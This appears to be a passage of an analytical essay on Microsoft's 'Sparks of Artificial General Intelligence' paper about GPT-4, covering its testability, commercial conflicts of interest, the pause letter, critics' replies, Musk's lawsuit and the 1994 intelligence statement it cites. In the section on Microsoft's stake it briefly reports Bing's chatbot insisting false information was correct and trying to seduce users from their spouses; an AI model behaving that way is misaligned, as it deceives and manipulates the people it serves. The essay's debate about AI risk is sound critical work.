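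Bender made a similar demand two years later, in a public debate with Bubeck on 25 March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that it takes extraordinary evidence to show that a language model understands, and that nobody should hide the data needed to verify the claim.

### What would have shown each claim to be false

Marcus wrote that the paper's core claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny" because scientists had no access to the training data. This treats two problems as one. Some claims can be tested only by people with the right access, while others would stay untestable even if OpenAI published everything it had, because no possible observation could show them to be false. Of the abstract's three claims, the charge best fits the general-intelligence label and least fits the claim about individual tasks.

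Some of the evidence for the claim that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems was numerical. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* reported that GPT-4 got 90% of its sums right, for numbers between 1 and 200, when it wrote out the steps. If that was the true rate, the same version should get about 180 of 200 fresh sums right, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that figure through luck alone) of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. A score of 150 would be seven standard deviations too low and would show that the reported rate was wrong.

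Two checks could have refuted the claim about the unicorn drawing. If GPT-4 usually misplaced the horn in repeated trials, the original success was a fluke. If the training data contained a unicorn written in TikZ, the task wasn't new. OpenAI had the model and the data and could have run either check, but almost nobody else could. This limited who could test the claim, though the claim was specific enough to be proved wrong.

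However, one good answer is enough to show that GPT-4 "could" solve a puzzle, and no number of later failures would change that. The claim that GPT-4 usually solves puzzles of that sort is much more interesting, and it is easier to refute because a high enough failure rate would contradict it. For tasks such as the egg puzzle, a single striking answer is little evidence of how often GPT-4 succeeds.

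The claim that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level" is vaguer, but researchers outside Microsoft could have made it precise. They could have drawn up a long list of tasks in the fields the abstract names, given a random sample to both GPT-4 and people, and had graders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. They would have had to state in advance how big a gap would count as "not close". If GPT-4 fell further behind than that in most of the fields, the claim would be false. They could have run this test on the public model in 2023, at some expense.

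"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" left the important choices open, including which people GPT-4 was supposed to be close to. Whether GPT-4's poor rating on Codeforces counts as "human-level" depends on that choice. People who enter programming contests are much better at programming than most people, so a rating that is very low among them might still be above that of an average person, who can't program at all.

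More evidence would not have settled whether one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI, because Marcus and Bubeck had no shared rule for getting from test scores to that label. Even if OpenAI had published the model, the training data and the code, and the two men had agreed on GPT-4's score on every possible test, Marcus could still have written that GPT-4 didn't have much to do with AGI, and Bubeck could still have called it an early version of one. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported that GPT-4 planned badly and remembered nothing between sessions, and Bubeck and his co-authors could treat any further failure that a critic found as one more thing the incomplete version lacked.

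Even so, a few observations would have counted against the label. If GPT-4 had turned out to be reciting memorized answers nearly everywhere, hardly anyone could reasonably have seen it as a general intelligence of any kind. The word "early" also implies a prediction, since we normally call something an early version only if later versions develop from it. If engineers eventually built an AGI by a quite different method, GPT-4 would look more like a dead end. But that might take decades, and we'd have to agree on what an AGI was to recognize one.

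A defender of the paper could say that the Microsoft team may have meant the label as a useful way to talk about GPT-4, not as a hypothesis. This is a fair reading of "could reasonably be viewed". Astronomers did something similar when they decided that Pluto was not a planet. No telescope could have proved them wrong, because they were settling how to use a word. But readers could easily have mistaken the Microsoft team's proposal about words for an experimental finding, since it came with 155 pages of experiments and had "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in the title.

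Bubeck was much more exact on Microsoft Research's podcast, where he said that proving mathematical theorems that people don't know how to prove would be a "very clean and clear demonstration". This is a proper test, with a result that both sides would recognize, and Bubeck himself said that GPT-4 failed it.

### A research paper without reviewers

Sap objected to the use of the research paper format, because an abstract, graphs and a list of references make a work look as if other scientists have examined it. Marcus objected to OpenAI and Microsoft for the same reason. Readers would have recognized the unicorn and the eggs as marketing if Microsoft had put them in an advertisement. Publishing them in a paper meant they could enter the scientific literature, and the pause letter soon cited the paper in a footnote as evidence that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

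"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" appeared on a public repository that does not require peer review, and there is no sign that a journal or conference ever published a reviewed version. Marcus thought that the AGI claim would never survive serious review. He was probably right about the label, since reviewers tend to ask authors to define their terms and tone down their titles. They might also have asked how often GPT-4 gave each answer and how people did on the same tasks. But like Marcus, they couldn't have searched the training data, and many of the individual results might well have passed.

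Machine learning researchers routinely post papers before peer review and sometimes never submit them, so it is unfair to single out the Microsoft team for posting a preprint. Alex Hanna found the same habit in OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks. By her rough count, 70 of its about 100 citations were to OpenAI's own unreviewed work. Bender's standing advice to listeners was to check the footnotes. Pointing out that the practice is common does little to reassure people who object to it altogether, as Hanna and Bender more or less did.

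Bender called the paper a "fan fiction novella", the rudest of the labels, and apologized only to writers of fan fiction. She also said that she hadn't read all of the paper, which was 154 pages long by her count, because she wasn't going to waste her time on the large parts that were GPT-4's output. That weakens her verdict on the experiments, since the output was most of the evidence and she couldn't judge answers she hadn't read. Her main objection depends less on the details. She argued that the team used tests of intelligence without defining intelligence or showing that the tests measured it in a language model, which psychologists would call a lack of construct validity. Someone could make that objection after reading the introduction and a few of the tests, and answering it would take an argument about the tests rather than more examples.

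Microsoft's researchers could also point to how much they had disclosed. In a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, they describe GPT-4 as "only a first step towards a series of increasingly generally intelligent systems", and the reporter noted how often they reminded readers that they had studied an early version, still in development. They admitted that their approach was informal, and the paper includes the failed Sudoku and the McDonald's at the wrong airport gate, failures one would not expect to find in a press release.

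Sap took the admission that the methods were informal as proof of his point. That seems harsh, because researchers ought to state the limits of their methods. But disclosing the weakness didn't remove it, and if the method was subjective and informal, the conclusion should have been tentative. The abstract was more or less tentative, but the title and Bubeck's tweet were not.

### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

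Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2023). On 23 January 2023, two months before the paper came out, Microsoft (2023) announced a further "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without giving the amount. AIwire's *Microsoft Solidifies Multi-year, Multi-billion Investment in OpenAI* (2023) mentions reports from earlier that month that Microsoft was seeking to invest $10 billion. If all these figures are right, the total came to about $13 billion.

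Under the January agreement, Microsoft would build OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products, and its cloud service, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's computing. Microsoft therefore stood to gain from GPT-4's reputation as both an investor and a seller.

Bing was the most visible of these products. On 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot used GPT-4 and said it had done so for five weeks, since about 7 February. Some of the publicity had been bad, and Fortune (2023) recalled that such chatbots could insist that false information was correct or try to seduce users into leaving their spouses. Eight days after the confirmation, Microsoft's researchers described an early version of the same model as a possible first form of AGI. In his tweet about the paper, Bubeck said his team had received access to GPT-4 "for our work on @Bing", so the research depended on the commercial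 partnership from the start.

The researchers also stood to gain personally. The New York Times reported that Microsoft had reorganized parts of its research labs to include several groups devoted to exploring the idea, and that Bubeck would run one of them. But the same story noted that claims about AGI can ruin a computer scientist's reputation, and Bubeck risked his own if his colleagues decided that he had wrongly seen general intelligence in a chatbot.

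Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it a reason to dislike the word AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) explains that an "AGI clause" would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The companies scrapped the clause in April 2026, when Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

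If the clause already applied in March 2023, declaring GPT-4 a finished AGI could have been very expensive for Microsoft. GPT-4 came nowhere near the contract's definition, so this point should not be given too much weight. Calling it an early and incomplete AGI brought the publicity without the legal risk. There is no evidence that the researchers had the contract in mind when they chose those words, but the clause does little to weaken the suspicion that the paper was marketing.

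Many people have since voiced that suspicion about the whole industry. Fortune (2025) reported that some academics saw many companies' claims about AGI as a way to get attention, and noted that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and energy. Bender (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined the field's name in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. The name has helped people raise money ever since, though one could say the same about the names of most research fields.

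None of this makes the findings false. The product of 116 and 114 is 13,224 regardless of who pays the researcher, and GPT-4's answer is either right or wrong. Who pays matters more where the researchers had to use their judgement. They had several months of conversations with GPT-4, and they chose which answers to print, how much space to give the failures and what to call the paper. An employee of Microsoft might lean towards the flattering choice without noticing. The claim that GPT-4 was close to human-level across many fields depends heavily on such choices, and the AGI label even more so. A reader therefore has good reason to discount both for Microsoft's interest while taking the arithmetic scores more or less at face value.

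### What Bubeck conceded

Bubeck and his coauthors don't seem to have answered Marcus, Sap or Bender point by point, but in interviews Bubeck granted more of the critics' case than the paper's title suggests.

Bubeck agreed that intelligence was "very hard to define", that we recognize it when we see it, and that nobody could explain GPT-4 by watching it. On the podcast, he compared large language models to a waterfall. Someone who watches a waterfall in summer and finds it frozen in winter will learn very little about the phases of water, because too much is going on at once. To make progress, physicists need to study a small amount of pure water in a controlled experiment. He wanted AI researchers to study small networks in the same way, using training data they had chosen themselves, as his team had done in the Lego project. Marcus had complained that scientists could learn little from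 a model whose contents were secret, and he wanted OpenAI to open up GPT-4. Bubeck thought they would learn little from watching a model of that size in any case, so he proposed building simpler ones.

At the 2025 debate, Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He thought benchmarks couldn't reveal it and people could judge it only by talking to a system and probing how deep it went. This is a reasonable defence of his team's method, since prepared tests do miss things that come out in a long conversation. But it also supports most of Marcus's objection to the label. If each person has to judge by probing the model, someone who finds no understanding in GPT-4 hasn't shown that Bubeck was wrong, and Bubeck's months of conversation don't oblige anyone else to agree with him.

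## Why people who expected AGI soon took up the claim

Some people who feared AGI read the Sparks paper as a warning, though Marcus and Bender thought it was marketing. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its pause letter within about a week. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who organized the letter, also cited it in TIME in April 2023. In February 2024, Elon Musk relied on it when he asked a court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI.

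### What might follow an incomplete AGI

These readers cared less about whether GPT-4 deserved the name AGI than about how soon a better system would arrive. An early version of AGI is alarming if the finished one is only a year or two away, even if the early version loses at tic-tac-toe. In March 2023 they had some reason to think progress was fast, because GPT-4 had done much better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam.

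Bubeck's list of what GPT-4 lacked, memory and the ability to learn, was also short. Some people who discussed the paper online thought programmers might be able to add both from outside the model without much trouble. One worried that GPT-4 was missing only something like the mental workspace in which people silently plan several steps ahead and store what matters, and that a single conceptual breakthrough might supply it. Tegmark suggested that engineers might build a human-level AI without copying the brain, just as they built aeroplanes long before anyone could build a machine that flew like a bird.

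Even if GPT-4 lacked only a few parts, those parts could be hard to add. Memory and learning are a large part of what people usually mean by intelligence, and nobody in these discussions had shown that adding them would make GPT-4 generally intelligent.

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared superintelligence, an AI far beyond human level, to an asteroid headed for Earth. One of the usual reasons for ignoring it, he wrote, was that it wouldn't hit us for a long time. He disputed this by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. He also cited the Microsoft paper for its "sparks" of AGI, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, for the view that GPT-4 basically passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

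These are opinions of well-informed people, and Tegmark's essay doesn't discuss any of the Microsoft team's experiments. He also defined AGI as AI that can learn and do most intellectual tasks that people can, "including AI development". GPT-4 couldn't easily learn a new concept, so it didn't meet his definition. He took the paper only as a sign that AGI was getting closer.

The definition includes AI development because Tegmark's fear depends on it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Human researchers take years to improve on a design, but Tegmark thought machines might take weeks or hours. He cited a prediction market forecast that the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than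 a year. If so, waiting for a complete AGI before taking precautions would leave very little time for them.

He called it naive to think that training ever larger language models was the fastest route to superintelligence, and noted that Einstein's brain had outperformed GPT-4 at physics on 12 watts of power and much less data. The objection that next-word predictors plan badly therefore doesn't defeat his argument, since an AGI might find a better design. But the Sparks paper also becomes less important to the argument. If the dangerous system will have a different design, GPT-4's abilities are evidence of how fast the field is moving, but little evidence of what that system will be like.

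### Precaution without proof

People take precautions against many things that they can't prove will happen. They buy fire insurance without any evidence that their own house will burn. One can put the case for a pause in the same terms. It is worth having if

p × r × H > C,

where p is the probability that carrying on at full speed ends in catastrophe, r is the share of that risk that the pause would remove, H is the harm a catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of the pause. Suppose that p is 1% and the pause would remove a hundredth of the risk. It then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected saving is 800,000 lives, which most people would probably think worth a six-month delay to the next chatbot.

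Marcus's complaint that nobody could test the AGI label is a weaker objection to the case for caution. Someone can favor caution because they see a modest chance that GPT-4's successors will be dangerous, without believing that GPT-4 was an early AGI.

Nobody knows p or r, and I chose values that suited the example, which is a fair criticism of most such calculations. When H is so large, almost any guess above zero will justify almost any measure. The calculation also suggests that the Sparks paper should have changed fewer minds than its fame implies. Anyone who already put p at 10% had enough reason to support a pause without the paper, while people who thought the chance negligible, as ethics researchers generally did, needed evidence. The "sparks" label isn't evidence, because no observation could refute it, so only the results on particular tasks could reasonably have raised anyone's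 estimate.

### The pause letter's argument

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) runs to only a few paragraphs, and much of it consists of rhetorical questions. Its argument is roughly this:

1. AI systems that can compete with human intelligence could do profound harm to society and humanity.
2. Present systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".
3. AI labs are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control.
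4. Developers should build powerful AI only when we are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and the larger the possible effects, the more confident we should be.
5. During a pause, labs and independent experts could write shared safety rules that would justify such confidence.

The signatories concluded that the six-month pause was necessary. They wanted it to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange a pause quickly. They didn't ask anyone to stop AI research in general. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and wrote that "that point is now".

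In its third footnote, the letter cites the Sparks paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as evidence for its statement about human-competitive systems. The institute's website dates the letter 22 March, the day the Sparks paper appeared, while the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers gave the date as Tuesday 28 March. Either way, the Sparks paper was less than a week old, and hardly anyone outside Microsoft and OpenAI can have had time to examine it properly.

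The letter doesn't call GPT-4 an AGI. Its phrase "human-competitive at general tasks" is closer to the abstract's claim that GPT-4 performed nearly at human level in many fields, and "becoming" weakens it further. The signatories could therefore have rejected the AGI label and kept their argument. But they needed GPT-4's abilities to be real and broad, and for evidence of that they relied on two companies that had an interest in saying so. The letter also leaves out contrary results in OpenAI's report, such as GPT-4's poor rating on Codeforces.

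Some of the letter's worries don't depend on its footnote to the Sparks paper. A model can flood the internet with propaganda and take over parts of many jobs whether or not it is generally intelligent. But the signatories also asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Sparks paper was their main evidence that this worry was urgent in March 2023.

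The claim about the race had a factual problem. Sam Altman said an earlier version of the letter had stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He said the company wasn't, and wouldn't start for some time. If he was right, a six-month pause would have done little to slow OpenAI, and its next model was further off than the signatories had thought.

It was also doubtful that a pause would work. Fortune (2023) quotes an opponent who thought only governments could enforce one, and that it would be "awful innovation policy" for them to halt technologies they didn't understand. Tegmark, who organized the letter, agreed that no company could pause alone. Six months later, according to The Guardian (2023), he said he had never expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" for their failure to stop. His explanation fits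 the letter's own description of the labs, but his low expectations make the letter look more like an attempt to start a public discussion than a plan he thought companies would follow.

### An unwelcome citation

The letter's first footnote cites 12 works to support the statement that human-competitive AI poses profound risks. The list is alphabetical by author, so Bender et al.'s "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes first, followed by *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of the safety tradition. Tegmark's own book, *Life 3.0*, is further down.

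"Stochastic Parrots" describes serious risks from large language models, but it does not support the idea that these risks come from the models being intelligent. None of them requires a model to compete with human intelligence, and the paper warned that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the wider criticism that the institute put imagined apocalypses ahead of problems such as racist and sexist bias.

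The four authors named in the footnote, including Gebru and Bender, replied on 31 March in a statement that DAIR (2023) published. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They attributed the talk of "powerful digital minds" to longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do now. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and thought it led its followers to ignore people whom AI was already hurting.

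They named three present harms that they said the letter didn't address. Companies were exploiting workers and taking massive amounts of data to make products that enriched a few people. Synthetic media was spreading, which reproduced oppression and damaged the supply of reliable information. Power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They are right that the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data. Their claim that it addresses none of these harms is less fair, because its first question is about propaganda and untruth, and it recommends the watermarks they had praised.

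Their objection to the language of minds was partly about responsibility. People who believe there is a sentient being behind a chatbot's text may trust it too readily, and may also blame it for harm that its builders caused. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They also noticed that the letter's fifth footnote gives eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. They pointed out that eugenics is a real practice that has done harm since the 19th century.

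The regulation they wanted had little to do with how powerful a model was. It would require companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, and ensure that people could always tell when they were looking at synthetic media. It would also make the firms that built generative systems responsible for their safety and accountable for their output. They also wanted protection against exploitative labour practices and a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' output.

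The "Stochastic Parrots" authors agreed with the letter more than their tone suggests. The signatories also asked for liability for harm caused by AI, outside audits, and new regulators, and both groups objected to leaving the decisions to "unelected tech leaders". In practice, they differed most over the pause. The letter treats the speed of development as the problem, while the "Stochastic Parrots" authors denied that the only choice was how fast to develop AI. They wanted regulators to change what companies built and how. A rule that made OpenAI publish GPT-4's training data would have done this and also helped outsiders check the Sparks paper, whereas a six-month pause would have done neither.

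### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, uses "criti-hype" to mean criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and repeats them as a reason for alarm. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors didn't use the word in their reply, but they made much the same charge. Fortune reported that Bender had also said on Twitter that the letter seemed to feed the hype around AI even as it claimed to point out the dangers.

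The third footnote is a good example of what she meant. Microsoft's researchers had claimed that GPT-4 was nearly human-level in many fields, but admitted in their paper that their methods were informal. The letter repeated the claim to a huge audience without the admission. This was probably better publicity for Microsoft than advertising, since readers tend to discount a company's praise of its own product but may take a warning about it more seriously.

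However, repeating a claim is hype only if the claim is exaggerated. If GPT-4 really was becoming competitive with people across many tasks, the signatories were passing on important news, and it was unfortunate but irrelevant that Microsoft also profited. Critics who call the letter criti-hype must therefore first show that the Sparks paper overstated what GPT-4 could do. Bender had argued elsewhere that it did, on the grounds that the tests didn't measure intelligence.

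Some critics also questioned the signatories' motives. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year. Several early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the institute then began to verify names. The funding is a reason to examine the letter carefully, but it doesn't affect the argument. The fake signatures mostly suggest haste.

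Tegmark answered the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, though he didn't name the "Stochastic Parrots" authors. He listed bias, discrimination, mass surveillance, lost jobs, growing inequality and many other problems, and said he supported more work on all of them. He thought that keeping quiet about superintelligence for their sake was like refusing to mention an asteroid because it would distract from climate change, and that the other risks would stop mattering if superintelligence caused human extinction in the coming decades.

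This is a good answer to anyone who says that only one kind of risk deserves discussion, but a weaker one to the critics who replied in March. They didn't think there was an asteroid, so they had no reason to accept the comparison, and Tegmark's last point depends entirely on the word "if". They also complained that warnings such as his made language models sound more capable than they were. His essay doesn't address that complaint, and it relies on the "sparks" paper without mentioning any of the doubts about it.

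### Mowshowitz's review

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the Sparks paper closely and was mostly unmoved, even though he fears that AI could cause a catastrophe. He introduced Microsoft Research with the aside "conflict of interest? what's that?" and thought that the authors had set out to make the case for a first version of AGI instead of exploring what the model could do. He didn't mind this very much, as long as they also reported the model's limits and readers knew what they were getting.

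He thought the method was largely to list tasks that GPT-4 had done well, and he wondered why some of them impressed the team so much. The rhyming proof about primes, for example, only required GPT-4 to turn a well-known text into verse, which he thought was easy for it. He suggested that getting it to write a poem that didn't rhyme would be a harder test. He thought the early tasks looked almost chosen to suit the strengths of GPT-3.5, the older model.

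Mowshowitz said he was definitely not on the critics' side, which he called "Team Stochastic Parrot", although he noticed "parrot-like shapes" in some of the answers. He thought he could see how GPT-4 was producing the effect in the Socratic dialogue, and called it a clever trick that deserved some credit. He was more impressed by GPT-4's advice on persuading people to get a Covid-19 vaccine. He rated this very good, ChatGPT's version not bad, and the messages governments had actually used terrible.

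He found the experiments with tools interesting but too leading. If a prompt tells a model that it can call a calculator or a search engine, it isn't very surprising when the model calls one. A better test would have made the use of the tool less obvious. When the team supplied commands that worked backwards and GPT-4 misused them, he suspected a familiar weakness with negation. But he loved one case in which GPT-4 responded to a reversed command with a complaint that the command was reversed.

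Mowshowitz disagreed with the paper mainly about planning. The Microsoft team had concluded from the arithmetic tests that GPT-4 couldn't plan ahead, because it did much better when it wrote out the steps. Mowshowitz thought it might be more accurate to say that the model couldn't take any step outside its context window, the text available to it when it predicts the next word. If so, GPT-4 could plan to some extent by writing its plan down. This matters to people worried about the next model, because it is much easier for a programmer to give a model space to write a plan than to give it a new ability. He also asked GPT-4 to devise a request for a poem that would test its own planning. The first time, it wrote the request itself as a poem. The second time, it asked for a poem in which each line was longer than the last, which can be done without planning.

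He thought the section on society mostly went over old material. He considered the feared "AI divide" more or less refuted already, since AI didn't look likely to be expensive for ordinary uses. At worst, some people would be a little behind. He added that at some point being behind would mean being dead, but that this was "not an economics problem".

Mowshowitz also thought the paper's list of future improvements mixed up abilities that cause intelligence with abilities that result from it. Continual learning might be a large step towards AGI, whereas more consistent answers might simply be a sign that a model had become more intelligent. Whether GPT-4 showed sparks of AGI depended on what one meant by AGI and how much further this kind of model could go. The paper hadn't answered that question or moved him much in either direction, and he still didn't think GPT-4 was that close to AGI.

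His review makes it harder to explain the critics' objections as a simple refusal to take AI seriously. He shared Marcus's complaint about the choice of tasks and his suspicion of Microsoft's interest, though if anything he had a reason to want the alarming conclusion. He had followed these models closely, so he probably learned less from the paper than most, and he said it would be more useful to less informed readers.

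Other readers checked the mathematics. One called a step "complete nonsense" in a GPT-4 proof that the paper had marked as correct. After others wrote out the missing algebra, he withdrew the criticism and called the proof incomplete. He proposed that future tests ask a model either to prove a statement or to find a counterexample, and that they include a slightly altered, false version of each statement. A model that had only learned what proofs look like would often "prove" the false version.

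### Musk asks a court to rule

Musk had helped found OpenAI and paid for much of its early work. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a California state court. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) rests on what he called the Founding Agreement, under which OpenAI would be a non-profit, develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, and keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise.

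In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk used the Sparks paper as evidence that GPT-4 was AGI. OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, but according to Musk, Microsoft's rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI. He argued that if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it, and OpenAI had broken its promise by handing it over. He therefore asked for a "judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence".

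His evidence was exam results, including a score of 77% on an advanced sommelier test, and several quotations from the paper. He wrote that Microsoft's own scientists "acknowledge" that GPT-4 attains a form of general intelligence, which makes them sound reluctant to say so, although critics had read the paper as an advertisement. In the complaint, he included the words "early (yet still incomplete)" each time he quoted the claim about AGI, but then said that OpenAI had reached "the threshold of AGI". That doesn't follow, since an incomplete version of AGI may be well short of it.

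The complaint also uses a looser definition of AGI, describing it as a machine with intelligence for "a wide variety of tasks like a human". It says that GPT-4 already beat people at a wide variety of economically valuable tasks. GPT-4 might have met this definition, but it fell far short of the stricter one in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

Musk's lawsuit shows that the abstract's careful wording didn't remove the legal risk to Microsoft. The technology writer M.G. Siegler expected Microsoft and OpenAI to argue that GPT-4 wasn't AGI and that the paper was flawed, and noted that Musk's lawyers were already preparing to reply that the companies had a business interest in saying so. Critics had argued a year earlier that Microsoft would profit if people believed its researchers, but in court the company would benefit if the judge rejected their claim.

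Under the licence, OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to decide when the company had reached AGI. Musk argued that it could no longer do this fairly. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, and most of its members left after he returned. Musk claimed that Altman and Microsoft had chosen their replacements, who lacked the expertise to judge and had every reason to put off a decision. AGI, he wrote, would be like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, always a day away. His point about incentives was fair, but he had incentives too. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

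OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). The dispute went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026, by which time it centred on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched itself unjustly. On 18 May the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, let alone whether GPT-4 was AGI.

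The jury's role was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers formally adopted its verdict two days later. Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary written some time after 10 August, reports that he asked for an early final judgment so he could appeal, and that the judge had not yet granted one. She had also appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. The remaining claims were mainly about competition, including a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had used exclusive licences and computing deals to shut out rivals such as xAI. She could probably decide those claims without ruling on what kind of intelligence GPT-4 had.

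## What the paper meant by intelligence

The Microsoft team took its definition of intelligence from a statement on intelligence research that 52 academics signed in 1994. The Sparks paper's introduction, which Bender read aloud on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, credits the definition to "a group of 52 psychologists".

Gottfredson (1997) reprinted the statement in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, with a history of how it came about. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. It adds that intelligence is more than book learning or "test-taking smarts".

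GPT-4 was good at some of the listed abilities, such as solving problems, but bad at planning and learning from experience. The definition sets no minimum number of abilities. The team could therefore call GPT-4 partly intelligent, while a critic could just as reasonably say that a machine that can't plan or learn isn't intelligent.

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, complain that definitions like this one are essentially lists of examples. They think a good definition should help people understand what counts as intelligence and what doesn't. The definition's remark about book learning helps a little with this, but it is awkward for the claim that a language model is intelligent, because such a model learns nearly everything from text.

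### The 1994 statement

In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and American society. Among other things, it claimed that differences in average IQ between racial groups might be partly genetic. Many critics called its view of intelligence outdated pseudoscience. Linda Gottfredson, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Delaware, thought these critics were misleading the public about her field and offered the Wall Street Journal an essay. The editor turned it down but said he would consider a short statement if she could get 10 to 15 experts to sign it within two weeks.

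Gottfredson wrote a draft, asked half a dozen leading researchers to check it, then faxed it to as many experts as she could reach. They could sign or decline but not change the wording, and she didn't tell them who else had signed. Of the 131 people she invited, 52 signed, 48 declined, and she listed the other 31 as "not located before deadline".

The 48 refusals are weaker evidence against the statement than they look. Only seven people said they declined because the statement didn't represent the mainstream of the field. Eleven said they didn't know enough to judge, and 30 had other reasons, such as fear of losing funding. Four of those who declined disputed the concept of general intelligence itself, and their objection matters more for the Sparks paper than the other reasons do. The 52 signatures don't show a consensus either, because about 40% of the people invited signed, and Gottfredson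 had drawn up the list. The signatories included an ecologist, Garrett Hardin, and an anthropologist, Vincent Sarich, though the Sparks paper described the group as psychologists.

The definition is the first of 25 numbered points, several of which are about race. The statement put the average IQ of white Americans at around 100 and Black Americans at around 85, with Hispanic Americans roughly midway, and denied that the tests were culturally biased against Black Americans. It said that nobody had a definitive explanation for these gaps, but that genetics "could be involved too". Mainstream scientists now regard the genetic explanation as discredited.

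Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, was among those who refused to sign. In an article published in 1996, after his death, he counted only ten experts on measurement among the signatories. He also thought the order of the points led readers towards a genetic explanation, whether or not Gottfredson had meant it to. The statement compared Black and white children from similar backgrounds, for example, but Campbell pointed out that Black and white parents with the same years of schooling had often attended schools of unequal quality. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, later reported that at least 20 signatories, including Gottfredson, had taken money from the Pioneer Fund, which it describes as white supremacist.

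The statement also estimated the heritability of IQ at 0.4 to 0.8. Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that comes from genetic differences, and it doesn't explain a gap between two populations. If a farmer sows one packet of mixed seed in a fertile field and a poor one, genes may cause most of the height differences within each field, but soil causes the whole difference between the fields. The statement more or less includes this caveat in its 22nd point, but a newspaper reader could easily have missed it.

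### Borrowing one point out of 25

Bender found the statement through the paper's footnote. It began by mentioning *The Bell Curve*, and she briefly hoped that psychologists were objecting to the book. When she read the points about race, she called them "flat out racism" and said she was astonished that the paper relied on them. Crediting a paper by Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, she argued that AGI researchers had adopted IQ research's idea that people can be ranked by a single quantity called intelligence, and were now trying to put computers in the same ranking. Bjarnason (2023) made the same connection on 12 April in *Linda Gottfredson*, linking to the Southern Poverty Law Center's profile of Gottfredson and noting that the Sparks paper had used her definition.

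Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a much broader version of the argument. They argue, according to DAIR's summary, that racism and other attitudes that drove the eugenics movement remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. The footnote fits their account, but one footnote is very little evidence about a whole movement. Bender went too far in the same way when she said that if you "scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist". Nothing in the Sparks paper suggests that its authors shared the views on race in the statement it cites. Hanna had a more plausible explanation, that computer scientists borrow from neighbouring fields whatever is convenient and looks scientific.

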